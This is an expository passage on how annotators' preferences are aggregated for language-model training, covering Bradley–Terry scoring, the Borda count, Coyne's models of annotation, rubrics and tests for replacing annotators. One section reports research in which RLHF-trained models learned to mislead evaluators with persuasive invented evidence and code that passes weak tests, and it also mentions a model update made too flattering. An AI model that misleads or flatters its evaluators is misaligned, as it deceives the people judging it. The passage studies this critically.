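Predicting individuals is also difficult. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They tried to predict about 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 people from what those people had revealed about themselves in other comments. The model did best when given each person's five comments most similar to the case, and did worse with 30.

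The model's accuracy with five comments was 71.4%, but about 70% of all verdicts are "not in the wrong", so a program that always gave that answer would be almost as accurate. The model's F1 of 62.6% suggests that it had learned something about the rarer verdict, though not enough to replace a person. Henderson and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which adding demographic groups to annotator models did not significantly improve them, possibly because people differ more as individuals than as members of groups.

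Annotator models look worth trying for a shop with a few regular clerks who each label thousands of descriptions. For a shop with hundreds of occasional contributors, soft labels or a few clusters are probably the better choice. Either way, the shop has one more reason to store who gave each answer, because it can't recover individual labels from a majority.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Developers of language models often ask people which of two outputs is better, and then need a score for each output. The usual formula comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every output a positive strength w, and let the odds that A beats B be w_A to w_B. The probability that A wins is then w_A / (w_A + w_B). If we write each strength as e^s, where s is the output's score, this becomes

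P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

Dividing this by the probability that B wins and taking the natural logarithm gives

s_A − s_B = ln [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)]

The model uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its predictions. The odds for two pairs can also determine the odds for a third. If A beats B by odds of 3 to 2 and B beats C by the same odds, then A must beat C by odds of 9 to 4, or about 69% of the time.

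Developers fit the scores by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. If 60% of people chose A over B, and there are no other outputs, this means minimising −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln (1 − P), where P is the model's probability that A wins. The slope is zero when 0.6/P = 0.4/(1 − P), so P is 0.6. The gap between the scores is ln (0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Treating the gap between two scores as strength of preference makes sense for one person whose choices are slightly random. If Helen picks A over B on six days out of ten, she probably finds the two almost equally good. But a 60/40 split can also come from 100 people who each make the same choice every time, and then the gap doesn't measure how much any of them cares. The 40 who prefer B might be mildly disappointed by A or unable to use it at all, and the gap would be 0.41 in either case.

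If everyone prefers A to B, even slightly, the fitted gap between the scores of A and B grows without limit unless the developers add a penalty for large scores. A trivial preference that everyone shares therefore produces a larger gap than strong preferences that conflict.

### When the minority cares more

Suppose that the 60% who favour A gain 1 unit of benefit from it, compared with B, while the 40% who favour B gain 5 units from B. The average benefit of choosing A instead of B is

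0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

On average, B is better by 1.4 units, but the fitted scores put A ahead.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a hypothetical example with the same structure. A company uses customer feedback to train a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather read about other topics than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the advice for most students but seriously harms those who can't see how to afford college without the grant.

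The problem would be easy to solve if annotators could report their benefits in units. Siththaranjan and his co-authors prove that ordinary least-squares regression on such reports learns the average benefit, even if the model doesn't know who gave which report. In the example, it would learn that B is better by 1.4 units.

The difficulty is comparing one person's units with another's. We can learn from Tom's choices that he prefers B, and if he is willing to gamble or trade, we may learn how much he prefers it to other things he could have. But this doesn't show that one of his units is worth as much as one of Helen's, since we could multiply all his numbers by ten without changing any of his choices. Many economists have concluded from this that adding up different people's benefits has no factual basis. Asking for ratings doesn't avoid the problem, because one person's 9 out of 10 may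 be another's 6, and asking how much people would pay favours the rich.

This objection is serious, but the comparison doesn't need to be exact. B remains better on average unless a unit for the people who favour B is worth less than 0.3 of a unit for the others (0.4 × 5 × 0.3 = 0.6). In the Pell Grant example, it is hard to believe that mild boredom matters as much as losing a chance to go to college. Counting votes also involves a comparison between people, since it treats every preference as equally strong.

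### The Borda count

With more than two outputs, the scores can depart even from majority rule. Siththaranjan and his co-authors show this for hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's answers but isn't among the model's inputs, such as the annotator's identity or instructions.

When a model is fitted to several people's comparisons of outputs, its scores provably rank the outputs by their Borda count, named after a voting rule from eighteenth-century France. An output's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of each pair being compared, and a model that can give any output any score.

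The reason is that, at the best fit, each output's total predicted wins against all its opponents must equal its actual wins. An output with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual ones.

Consider three descriptions. Sixty per cent of customers rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. Its average is 60%. B loses to A but beats C with everybody's support, so its average is (40 + 100)/2, or 70%. B therefore gets the highest score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures gives:

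| Comparison | Customers who prefer the first | The fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that most customers prefer B to A, but most prefer A. No other scores fit the three comparisons better overall, because customers' tastes don't lie along a single scale.

B may well be the better compromise, since it is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. But the ranking of A and B depends on C. If the shop deletes C, which nobody likes best, A wins by 60 to 40. In an election, the list of candidates is fixed before people vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's point that RLHF has no such list, because the possible outputs are endless and the model that produces them changes as the data comes in. Developers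 who collect comparisons against many bad answers could therefore unintentionally change which good answer comes first.

Annotators could also change the result on purpose. If the 60% who like A best falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, putting A first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. A repeat test wouldn't catch them, because they could give the same false answers again.

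### When majorities go in a circle

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If a third of customers rank the descriptions A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle. When Helen's preferences formed a cycle, it was reasonable to ask her whether she had made a mistake. Here every customer's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only in the majority preferences.

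Each description wins half of its comparisons on average, so all three get the same score. The fitted model predicts an even split for every pair, although every pair splits two to one. If the three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of customers, A narrowly comes first, even though 66% prefer C to A.

No algorithm can remove the cycle, because whichever description it ranks first, there is another that two-thirds of customers prefer. The shop can show different descriptions to different customers, or it can pick a rule for choosing one and tell its clerks the rule.

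It can also have the model estimate how divided people are. Siththaranjan and his co-authors train models to estimate a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single number. This does for comparisons roughly what soft labels do for votes. They tried it on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the ranges showed where the two aims conflicted. Choosing answers that scored well even at the low end of their range made the scoring model much less likely to favour harmful answers to "jailbreaks", prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules. The shop still couldn't learn from this method that the 40% who prefer B care five times as much, because the annotators only said which description they preferred.

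## What preference judgements stand for in language-model training

Suppose the shop uses its clerks' comparisons to train a language model that writes product descriptions. Chatbot developers do this on a much larger scale with RLHF. The philosopher Steve Coyne sets out the process in four steps (Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*):

1. Annotators compare several outputs for the same prompt and rank them by some criterion, such as helpfulness.
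2. If several people judged the same outputs, the developers aggregate their answers, for example by majority vote.
3. The developers fit a reward model, which learns from these rankings to score any output. They usually use the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. The language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They still need people to make the comparisons.

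In step 4, a language model that pursued the score without limit would soon find strange outputs that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. For a prompt x and an output y, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the language model now gives the output, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each output's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

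Suppose the shop's model started out writing short and long descriptions equally often, and 60% of the clerks' choices favour short ones, so the two scores differ by 0.41. If β is 1, the trained model writes short descriptions 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds of a short description become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model writes them 98% of the time. An engineer may choose β only to keep training stable, but it also determines how often the model writes the long descriptions that the minority preferred.

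Saghafian and Idan describe this penalty as a way to stop a model from "overfitting" to human preferences. But the penalty's weight, β, is usually the same for every prompt, so it limits the influence of good judgements as much as that of bad ones.

### What should the manager do when she disagrees?

Suppose the shop's manager finds in the comparisons that most clerks chose a long description where she would have chosen the short one. Coyne distinguishes three models of the annotator's role, and the manager should respond differently under each.

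Under the extension model, the clerks apply her preferences to cases she has no time to judge herself. They got this one wrong, so she can overrule them. Under the evidence model, their choices are evidence of something she may not know, either about the kettle or about what customers like. She may still disagree after considering that evidence, but ignoring it would be irrational. Under the authority model, the people who chose were entitled to do so, and she should use the long description even if they haven't convinced her.

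The roles also call for different ways of running the project:

| What the answers are | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement between annotators | One verdict is usually enough |
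| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | By agreement between annotators | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Not by agreement or the designers' labels | Keep the share of votes |
| An exercise of authority | A random, representative sample of the public | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Not by agreement or the designers' labels | Depends on what is fair, though majority rule is a common starting point |

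Coyne rules out agreement as a check in the last two rows because answers should differ when the public is divided. Repeat questions can still help identify people who click at random.

If the shop wants to know whether a kettle could hurt someone, it needs to hear from people with weak hands or poor eyesight, who may notice dangers that others miss. But a group that makes up 1% of customers will be absent from more than a third of random panels of 100. Coyne therefore recommends diversity for finding harms, and proportional representation for measuring opinion or exercising authority.

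The authority model needs the most defence, because nobody gains a right to decide how a chatbot behaves just by taking a job as an annotator. Coyne suggests that a group could gain some authority if it represents the public and the company agrees to be bound by its decisions, just as a government may be bound by the decisions of an independent agency it has set up. One objection is that the company still writes the questions and counts the votes. Coyne replies that the company can avoid interfering once the process is running. That seems possible, but only if the company carries out some decisions it dislikes instead of treating them as advice.

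### Whose preferences did InstructGPT learn?

In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Long Ouyang and colleagues were unusually direct about whose preferences the annotators' judgements stood for. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning the researchers' preferences and, by proxy, OpenAI's. The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They also screened applicants for agreement with their own judgements, with a soft cut-off of 75%, and graded the answers applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. Coyne classes this as extension, and no other classification seems to fit.

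Even so, the screened annotators agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. When two annotators choose different outputs, at least one of them didn't choose the one the researchers would prefer, so by the project's own standard the average annotator was wrong at least 13% of the time.

Anthropic took a different approach that year when it trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless. Yuntao Bai and colleagues wrote that, for the most part, "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see ...". They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. The workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Such low agreement would be a serious problem for a project that relied on workers to extend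 its researchers' judgement.

Coyne classes the crowdworkers' answers in Anthropic's project as evidence, partly because Bai and colleagues appealed to the "wisdom of the crowd". But it isn't clear what the answers were evidence of. The crowdworkers were not a representative sample of a community, and Bai and colleagues said they wanted to test training techniques, not to define "helpful". Perhaps they didn't need to decide what the comparisons stood for.

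DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, also from 2022, is another debatable case. Annotators judged whether its replies broke rules such as a ban on financial advice. Coyne treats their answers as evidence because it seems possible to apply such a rule objectively. But DeepMind chose the rules, so when it's unclear whether a reply breaks one, the annotator has to work out what DeepMind meant.

His main example of authority is jury learning, in which a designer decides whose predicted votes count. Gordon and colleagues stress who is judging, but their jurors have only the power the designer gives them.

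### Does RLHF use the annotator's own judgement?

Saghafian and Idan argue that RLHF helped turn language models into centaurs, because it trains them directly on people's subjective preferences instead of treating people as oracles or teachers.

This contrast disappears when annotators' judgements are meant to stand for someone else's preferences. If d denotes the designers, the correct answer to comparison x is g(x, d). Annotator 17 makes a label error when she reports her own preference, g(x, 17), and it differs from theirs. She is an oracle again, but she now has to report someone else's taste instead of a fact about the record. Saghafian and Idan's claim therefore does not describe what the annotators were for in the InstructGPT paper, one of their leading examples of RLHF.

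The weaker claim that RLHF puts somebody's judgement into the model is still true, because the designers' preferences are subjective too. Some of the annotators' taste also gets in, because screening and instructions never remove it completely. The original claim fits Anthropic's project much better than OpenAI's, although even Anthropic's reward model learned a blend of many people's answers that may not match any one person's judgement.

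Both companies used much the same algorithm, so one has to read the instructions and the hiring criteria to find out whose judgement a model learned.

### What goes wrong when the roles are confused

Coyne describes three ways a project can fail because its designers haven't settled what annotators are for. In one, which he calls self-defeat, parts of the pipeline work against each other. Suppose a company wants to know how a community feels about certain jokes, but drops any annotator who agrees with its staff on less than 75% of test questions. Everybody agrees on half of these questions. On the other half, the same 40% of people always disagree with the majority, and the staff side with the majority. The minority agree with the staff on only 50% of the questions, so the company drops them all. Its data then show everyone agreeing on jokes that divide the community 60 to 40.

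Fragmentation happens when vague instructions lead annotators to answer different questions. OpenAI, for example, told its annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Given that instruction, one annotator might apply company policy, another her own standards, and a third what she thinks most people believe. Coyne suggests that this could partly explain why annotators in RLHF projects often disagree. A company could check this by asking a sample of annotators which question they were answering.

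Misattribution occurs when a company publicly misdescribes how its pipeline works. For example, its staff might remove everyone who disagrees with them, and the company might then announce that the public chose its chatbot's values. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", because responsibility for the chatbot's harmful answers seems to pass to the annotators while the company keeps control.

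### Can one project combine the roles?

Coyne thinks extension and authority can't be combined, because annotators can't decide independently if the company selects them for agreeing with it. Extension and evidence also usually conflict, since the designers' opinion and the facts are different targets. The exception is a designer who wants to follow the facts or the community. If the manager wants whichever description customers like, the clerks extend her judgement by finding out what customers like.

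That exception may cover a feature of InstructGPT that Coyne criticises. OpenAI asked prospective annotators how well they could identify speech that was sensitive for different groups, and he thinks this question belongs to the evidence model. But the researchers may have wanted annotators who could recognise insults the researchers would have missed.

Coyne thinks evidence and authority are the easiest pair to combine. He cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to get the facts right and because courts choose jurors at random.

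But he mainly recommends dividing annotation by topic and running a separate pipeline for each. A company can reasonably decide its chatbot's tone, since the product and reputation are its own. Whether a word is offensive depends largely on a community's standards, so the company should collect evidence about them. It needs people who know about medicines to judge the correct dose of one. He favours giving representatives of the public real authority on political controversies. His example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The public may have a claim to decide whether the chatbot answers, but who won is a fact that annotators can't change by voting.

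Separate pipelines cost more, and somebody still has to decide what to do when an answer is accurate but offensive. Coyne points out that a single pipeline also weighs these qualities against each other, only less visibly. He would use the same three models to decide who sets the weights. This is consistent, but somebody has to choose which model to use for that decision too, and in practice the company will probably choose.

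### When the more convincing answer is wrong

A pipeline can also make the opposite mistake of using preferences to settle a question of fact. Saghafian and Idan note that the share of users who find a chatbot helpful is a different measure from the share of its answers that are correct. Training a model to improve one can leave the other unchanged.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the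 models' outputs before and after RLHF. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced an output.

The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One had learned from Chatbot Arena, where users say which of two answers is better, and the other from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

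| Reward during training | Rise in outputs that people judged correct | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that people judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preferences (passages) | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Judgements of arguments (passages) | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Two easy tests (programs) | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

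After RLHF, the outputs' correctness barely changed. In one case, evaluators' accuracy was below chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. But few people can read 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, in three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests.

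Later work casts doubt on how much this shows about ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported major bugs in the training setup. The code had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models weren't given the passage either. As a result, training could improve little besides how persuasively the model wrote.

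When they gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer language model that could handle them, accuracy rose along with the reward. They repeated only the experiment with general preferences and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The missing text also can't explain everything, because the newer model's accuracy didn't fall during training even when they shortened the passages again. Wen and colleagues replied that many developers have to shorten long texts, and that a reward model without the passage is like a busy person who has no time to read it.

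So the original experiment is good evidence of what can happen when the judge can't check the facts, but not of how often this happens in normal training. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the update had made the model too flattering. OpenAI later said that one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' ratings differ from hired annotators' comparisons, but with either, a model can earn a higher score by pleasing someone without being right.

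### Automatic checks where an answer can be verified

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

Developers now commonly use automatic checks to reward models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model describes a typical example. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming problems it ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because a language model may find ways to exploit them. For general requests, where no program could check the answer, it used reward models trained on preferences.

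The shop could divide its questions in the same way. It could reward the matching model for agreeing with the model numbers on the boxes, and the writing model for stating a kettle's capacity correctly. It would still need people to say which description is nicer to read.

An automatic check can be a poor standard too. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward was based on only the two easiest tests per problem, out of an average of 34. The model learned to write code that passed simple tests but was still wrong. Faulty tests like those that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified would instead penalise correct programs if used in training.

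### How rubrics bring judgement back in

Many answers are too open-ended for a simple check but still have parts that someone could verify. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions. A language model judged whether an answer met each criterion, and one version of the reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

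reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the shop gives a description five points for stating the capacity, three for mentioning the automatic switch-off and two for staying under 20 words. The short kettle description scores 7 out of 10 and the long one scores 8. If the manager swaps the points for the switch-off and the word limit, the short one wins by 8 to 7. A program could check all three criteria, but it can't determine how many points brevity should get.

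People also make judgements when they choose a rubric's criteria. A criterion such as "pleasant to read" is still a matter of taste, and the result depends on what the model applying it treats as pleasant. Experts have to use judgement too. For HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote criteria and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. It is usually easy to check whether a reply tells a patient to call an ambulance, but someone has to decide how many points that should earn compared with explaining the diagnosis clearly.

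Coyne's three models therefore also apply to the people who write the rules. He discusses Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges outputs by written principles. When Anthropic's staff write the principles, the method extends their judgement. In a later experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans helped to choose the principles, and their role comes closer to the authority model. In both versions, the language model still has to interpret words such as "harmful", and Coyne suggests that it draws on how people used them in its pretraining data.

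Written criteria have the advantage that people can argue about them. A clerk who thinks the manager overvalues brevity can see that the criteria give it two points and ask for one. She would find it much harder to locate the same preference in a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons.

### Testing with simulated annotators

Researchers often test reward-learning methods with simulated labels instead of labels from people. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the standard approach, since experiments with people are expensive. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent moves around a map and earns a reward for reaching treasure only if it has already collected a key. A program that knows this rule gives each attempt an exact total score, and the reward model has to work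 out the rule from the scores.

Early and colleagues list three differences between a person and a program that labels attempts in a person's place. The program gives exact scores, while people find it easier to compare two attempts or call one good or bad. It can easily label thousands of attempts, while human labels are scarce. It also makes no mistakes unless researchers add them. When they added random errors, their method got worse only gradually, which is encouraging, but they didn't test the other two differences. Differences of taste also don't average out with enough answers, as random errors do.

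People's ratings can also depend on the order of events. Psychologists have found that people remember an experience largely by its best or worst moment and its end, so someone rating a holiday may give too little weight to a dull week in the middle. Early and colleagues have a method that can learn such patterns, but they leave open whether a holiday-planning program should then aim for a wonderful last day or a good holiday throughout. That depends on whether the rating is a mistake about how enjoyable the holiday was or a true report of what the person values.

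An oracle program can't be persuaded by a confident argument, so a test that uses one as the annotator can't show whether a model has learned to mislead people. A simulated annotator needs some human weaknesses to reveal that problem. Wen and colleagues designed their programming reward after watching their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

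## Dividing subjective judgements between people and models

A language model can also supply some of the judgements itself, so that the shop pays its clerks only for the descriptions the model finds hard. Systems that divide factual records in this way rely on a short argument:

1. If a model's confidence in a label is low, the label is likely to be wrong.
2. A person is more likely than the model to label such a record correctly.
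3. So the records with low confidence should go to a person.

Both premises need a ground truth, because without one a label can't be wrong and a person can't correct it. Zeng and colleagues, for example, treat human labels as the ground truth in HyPAC. That is reasonable for the addresses in Yi's medical directories, because anyone can check them against the printed page. When a model labels a description "good", it is much less clear what would make that label wrong.

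The argument still works when Helen teaches a model her own taste, because she can settle any description for which the model's prediction is uncertain. It stops working when the shop wants to know what its customers like but asks only one clerk.

### What a score of 0.6 can mean

Suppose the model gives a description a score of 0.6 for "good". If "good" means that the description states the kettle's capacity correctly, the score reflects uncertainty about a fact, which Ruth can settle by reading the box.

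If "good" means that customers like the description, and 60% of them do, one person's answer is weak evidence of whether the description is good. If she likes it, 40% of the other customers will disagree with her, and if she doesn't, 60% will. Two customers chosen at random will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, however carefully they read.

The model does better here. If it answers "good", 40% of customers disagree, compared with an average of 48% if the shop uses a randomly chosen person's answer. The second premise therefore fails even though the person made no mistake, because one person's answer doesn't reliably predict the others' answers when the group is divided.

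Partitioning can also give one person a lot of influence. Suppose the model labels 800 of 1,000 descriptions and sends the 200 most divisive ones to Tom, who likes long descriptions. His taste then decides the cases on which customers disagree most. Learning to defer would give Tom too little influence if the shop used majority labels as its standard, because it would count his minority preferences as errors and learn not to send him descriptions.

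A contested record needs judgements from a sample of people. Twenty randomly chosen customers are enough to tell a divided public from a nearly unanimous one, but too few to tell 60% agreement from 50%.

### What an error guarantee promises

HyPAC's error guarantee counts disagreement among people as model error. Suppose one random customer labels each calibration record, and customers split 60 to 40 on 20% of the records. Even if the model gives the majority's answer on all of these, it will appear wrong on 40% of them, which adds 8 percentage points to the overall error rate. If the limit is 5%, HyPAC has to send many of these records to people.

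HyPAC's measured error on those records then falls from 40% to zero, because the person's label is the ground truth by definition. But other customers would reject the person's label 48% of the time and the model's 40%, so the shop would be paying for labels that customers reject slightly more often.

Using the majority's answer as the ground truth avoids this, but the guarantee then covers only agreement with the majority. Suppose the final labels always match the majority, so the reported error is zero. If customers split 95 to 5 on half the descriptions and 60 to 40 on the other half, a random customer disagrees with 22.5% of the labels on average. If the same 40% of customers are in the minority on every 60-to-40 description, they disagree with at least half of all the labels.

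### Learning which comparisons need a person

*Hybrid Preferences* (2025), by Lester James Miranda and colleagues, describes a way to divide preference comparisons between people and a language model without relying on a model's confidence. The researchers built MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, each labelled by both people and a language model. They trained another model to predict how well a reward model would perform when trained on a given mixture of the two kinds of label. The system chooses the mixture with the best predicted performance and sends each comparison to a person or a model accordingly.

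On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the chosen mixtures of human and model labels did 7–13% better than either kind alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

RewardBench labels one output in each pair as better, and a reward model passes if it scores that output higher. This test makes sense when one program works and the other has a bug, but it can't show whether a mixture preserves a minority's preferences, and people do disagree about these comparisons. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports human agreement on MultiPref of only 0.28, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The shop could keep the method and change the test, for example by choosing the mixture that best predicts what share of customers will prefer each description.

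### When annotators see the model's answer first

Many systems show people the model's label and ask them to review it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects subjective labels. They hired 410 people to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 labels.

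A control group worked without suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a list of suggested tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as highlighted answers on the form. The researchers also repeated parts of the experiment with a Llama model and with conversations from Boston.

In the main experiment, annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without them. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for some of the extra time. They reported more confidence in their answers, but did not do significantly better or worse on questions that tested whether they understood the task.

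Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format. The control group applied the label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data to four excerpts, while the group that saw a plain list applied it to 19. A health department could easily draw the wrong conclusion about its community from labels like these.

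Some of the change may have been an improvement, because anyone choosing from 20 labels will occasionally overlook one. But the judgements were subjective, so the researchers had no correct labels to check the added ones against. They could only see that people had moved towards the model's interpretation.

In the shop, highlighting "good" as the suggested answer could hide the disagreement that triggered the request for human help. If 60% of people would rate a description "good" without the highlight, and half of the others accept the suggestion, the recorded approval rate will be 80%.

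Labels from people who have seen a model's suggestions also make the model look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the control group's majority labels and got an average F1 of 0.47. The same outputs scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 with labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Neither model had changed, but the labels used to score them now included many of the models' own answers. Having five people review every excerpt didn't prevent this, because all five had seen the same suggestions.

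The two models also agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the control group. Sending people only the records on which two models disagree, as Yi does with directory entries, could therefore miss many excerpts that people interpret differently from both models. Showing a person two conflicting answers may, as Yi argues, reduce the influence of any one suggestion, but it doesn't help with records on which the models agree.

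The people in this experiment were crowdworkers, and experts might resist suggestions more. A shop that wants to use suggestions could ask clerks for an answer before showing them the model's label, then store both answers. Either way, it should test the model on a random set of records that people labelled without seeing its suggestions.

### Can the model replace an annotator?

A shop might go further and replace some of its clerks. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether this is justified. The test needs at least three people, and 50 to 100 records are usually enough. For questions with a fixed set of answers, it works like this:

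1. Leave out one person, such as Tom.
2. For each record, calculate what share of the remaining annotators chose the model's label, and what share chose Tom's.
3. Count how often the model does at least as well as Tom, and how often Tom does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from Tom's figure, because the model is cheaper, and test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the result.
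5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for making several comparisons. The model passes if it wins at least half of them.

The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets and six models, including GPT-4o. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Whether a model passed depended heavily on the question. In a dataset about emotional support for queer youth, every model passed when judging how sensitive a response was, but every model failed on four of the ten aspects.

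A model can pass without reproducing the range of people's opinions. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the highest possible score under this way of scoring, because it never does worse than the person left out.

Suppose 60% of people like any given description, and the three clerks are a random sample of people. A program that always answers "good" without reading anything will do at least as well as the left-out clerk on about 94% of descriptions, and the clerk will do at least as well as the program on about 86%. With 0.1 subtracted from the clerk's figure, the program will usually pass the test on 100 descriptions. If the shop then replaces all three clerks with the program, its records will omit the 40% of people who don't like each description.

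This is an extreme case, because the clerks agree no more than they would by chance. Calderon and colleagues warn that the result is less reliable when human agreement is low, and they call for other methods on inherently subjective tasks. But the proof about the majority's answer doesn't depend on low agreement.

Omar and colleagues designed a newer test for projects in which different people label different records. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each record, replaces one with the model's and compares agreement with and without the replacement. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.28, disagreement is 0.72, so agreement may fall to about 0.21. A model passes only if agreement stays above that limit with statistical confidence.

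The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. The test worked well where correct answers were available. On a set of photographs, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

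A pass is harder to interpret for questions of taste. Adding the model's labels increased agreement in 49 of the 71 passing cases. This helps if the shop wants the answer people share, but it may also mean that the model's labels hide some of their differences. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter version of the test, which a model fails if it raises agreement too much. They tried it only in simulations.

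They also suggest running the test separately for each group of annotators. In simulations with two groups, a model that followed the larger group usually passed the ordinary test, while one that followed a much smaller group rarely did. On DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for conversations, four models passed when the researchers drew panels from all annotators. Only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

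This suggests that a good overall result can hide poor agreement with a group, but it doesn't prove that the three models agreed poorly with Latinx annotators. A model can also fail a test because the data leave too much uncertainty, and it is more likely to fail at least one test when it has to pass 13.

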